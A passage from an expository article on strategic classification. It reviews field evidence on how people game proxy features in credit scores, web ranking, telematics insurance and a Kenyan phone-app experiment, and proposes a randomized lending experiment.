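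Their study can't show how much damage the trade did. The data end several years before companies began selling these accounts in 2007, and the economists chose an unusually good account to estimate the largest likely gain. They did not try to count the buyers, who are almost impossible to identify in credit records. They mention a report by the rating agency Fitch, which found authorised-user accounts in the files of mortgage borrowers who defaulted despite high scores. More than a third of all files contain such accounts, so that finding means little without the same figure for borrowers who repaid.

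Even without those accounts, the score was not a causal classifier. Its inputs came from a pool of 312 summaries of people's credit records, such as the age of the oldest account and the number of serious late payments. Many of these probably reflect habits and circumstances that also affect later repayment. The case supports dropping or discounting a proxy that people can buy, but the score kept many other proxies that take longer to acquire.

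### A tag that Google stopped using

Google similarly stopped using the keywords tag to rank web pages. The tag is a list of terms that a page's owner can put in the page's code, where visitors don't see it. Owners had filled it with popular but irrelevant terms to attract traffic.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, a measure that is this easy to inflate should get a weight close to zero. The tag probably also added little, since Google could analyse the page's text directly. Kühne and colleagues, who describe the case, give no figures for the quality of the results before and after, so the case shows what a company with a great deal of data chose to do, but not how much the choice helped.

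Google still ranks pages by their content and did not need to switch to causes of relevance. Owners can change content too, though doing so usually makes the page somewhat worse for readers.

### Drivers who know they are being tracked

Harsh braking and speeding cause accidents, so a causal classifier for car insurance would use them. Insurers can record both with telematics devices, which track driving. *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025) studied a field experiment that an insurance company ran with a car rental firm, and found that people drove differently while a device was tracking them.

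The drivers really did change how they drove, which presumably changed their risk of an accident during those weeks. But an insurer tracks people for a limited time and then uses the recordings to predict how they will drive later. The recordings show how people drive when they are observed, which is only a proxy for how they ordinarily drive.

Lee and colleagues found that it isn't enough for an insurer to correct for the average change, because the size of the change was related to how people usually drive, which the insurer can't see. Suppose a careful driver normally brakes hard twice in every hundred kilometres and a careless one ten times, and that these figures fall to one and three under observation. The average fall is four, so an insurer that adds four back estimates five and seven. If it charges more to people above eight, it treats both drivers as careful.

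A firm that overlooks this relation can more than double its misclassification rate, even if it knows that people drive differently when tracked. It would then have done better with ordinary customer profiles. Some of the change in driving also continued after tracking ended, and its size and direction differed from driver to driver.

This is field evidence against Lemma 2's assumption that people don't act on hidden causes, because the drivers' responses depended on the trait the insurer wanted to know. It is also a case in which a classifier built on a recorded cause can do worse than one built largely on proxies. But the drivers were reacting to being tracked, and people who knew exactly how a formula scored their driving might have behaved differently.

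### What the Kenyan experiment can show

The Kenyan phone-app experiment gives the clearest measurement of gaming. The experimenters set the rewards and decided who saw the formula, so they could separate the effect of knowing the formula from other changes in behaviour. When people knew the formula, rules that accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change lost about a third as much accuracy as standard rules.

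Those better rules weren't causal classifiers, since sending more texts doesn't make anyone a high earner. A classifier restricted to causes would probably have had no features. The experiment is strong evidence that people can make proxies less reliable, but it also shows that reweighting the proxies can prevent much of that loss.

The study's cost estimates may not apply to lending. Participants could earn at most 1,000 shillings, and someone can send ten extra texts in an afternoon. Getting a degree or a better job takes much longer, and people would do it to get a mortgage only if the loan was worth that effort to them.

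### The missing comparison

No field study appears to have compared a causal classifier with one that uses all features while people responded to both.

| Evidence | Who responded to the rule or the tracking | Did it compare causal features with all features? |
|---|---|---|
| Nastl and Hardt | Nobody | Yes |
| Avery and colleagues | Nobody yet; the economists simulated the change | No, they dropped one kind of proxy |
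| Google's keywords tag | Website owners | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Drivers | No, they compared tracked driving with customer profiles |
| The Kenyan experiment | Phone users | No, every feature was a proxy |
| The light tunnel of Kühne and colleagues | An automated opponent | Yes |

The light tunnel comes closest in design, but its opponent could choose only among settings the researchers had prepared and had no hidden knowledge or budget of its own.

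A lender could provide the missing evidence by randomly assigning applicants to one of two published rules, one based on income and the other on income and degrees. It would also have to lend to some of the people each rule rejects, and wait long enough for people to change jobs or finish courses.

The experiment can be smaller when people respond more. In the lending example, if everyone gets a degree, the two rules are right 65 and 50 percent of the time. With about 170 applicants in each group, all with known outcomes, the lender would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If only 30 percent of non-graduates get a degree, the rules are right 65 and 64 percent of the time, and the lender would need about 36,000 applicants in each group.
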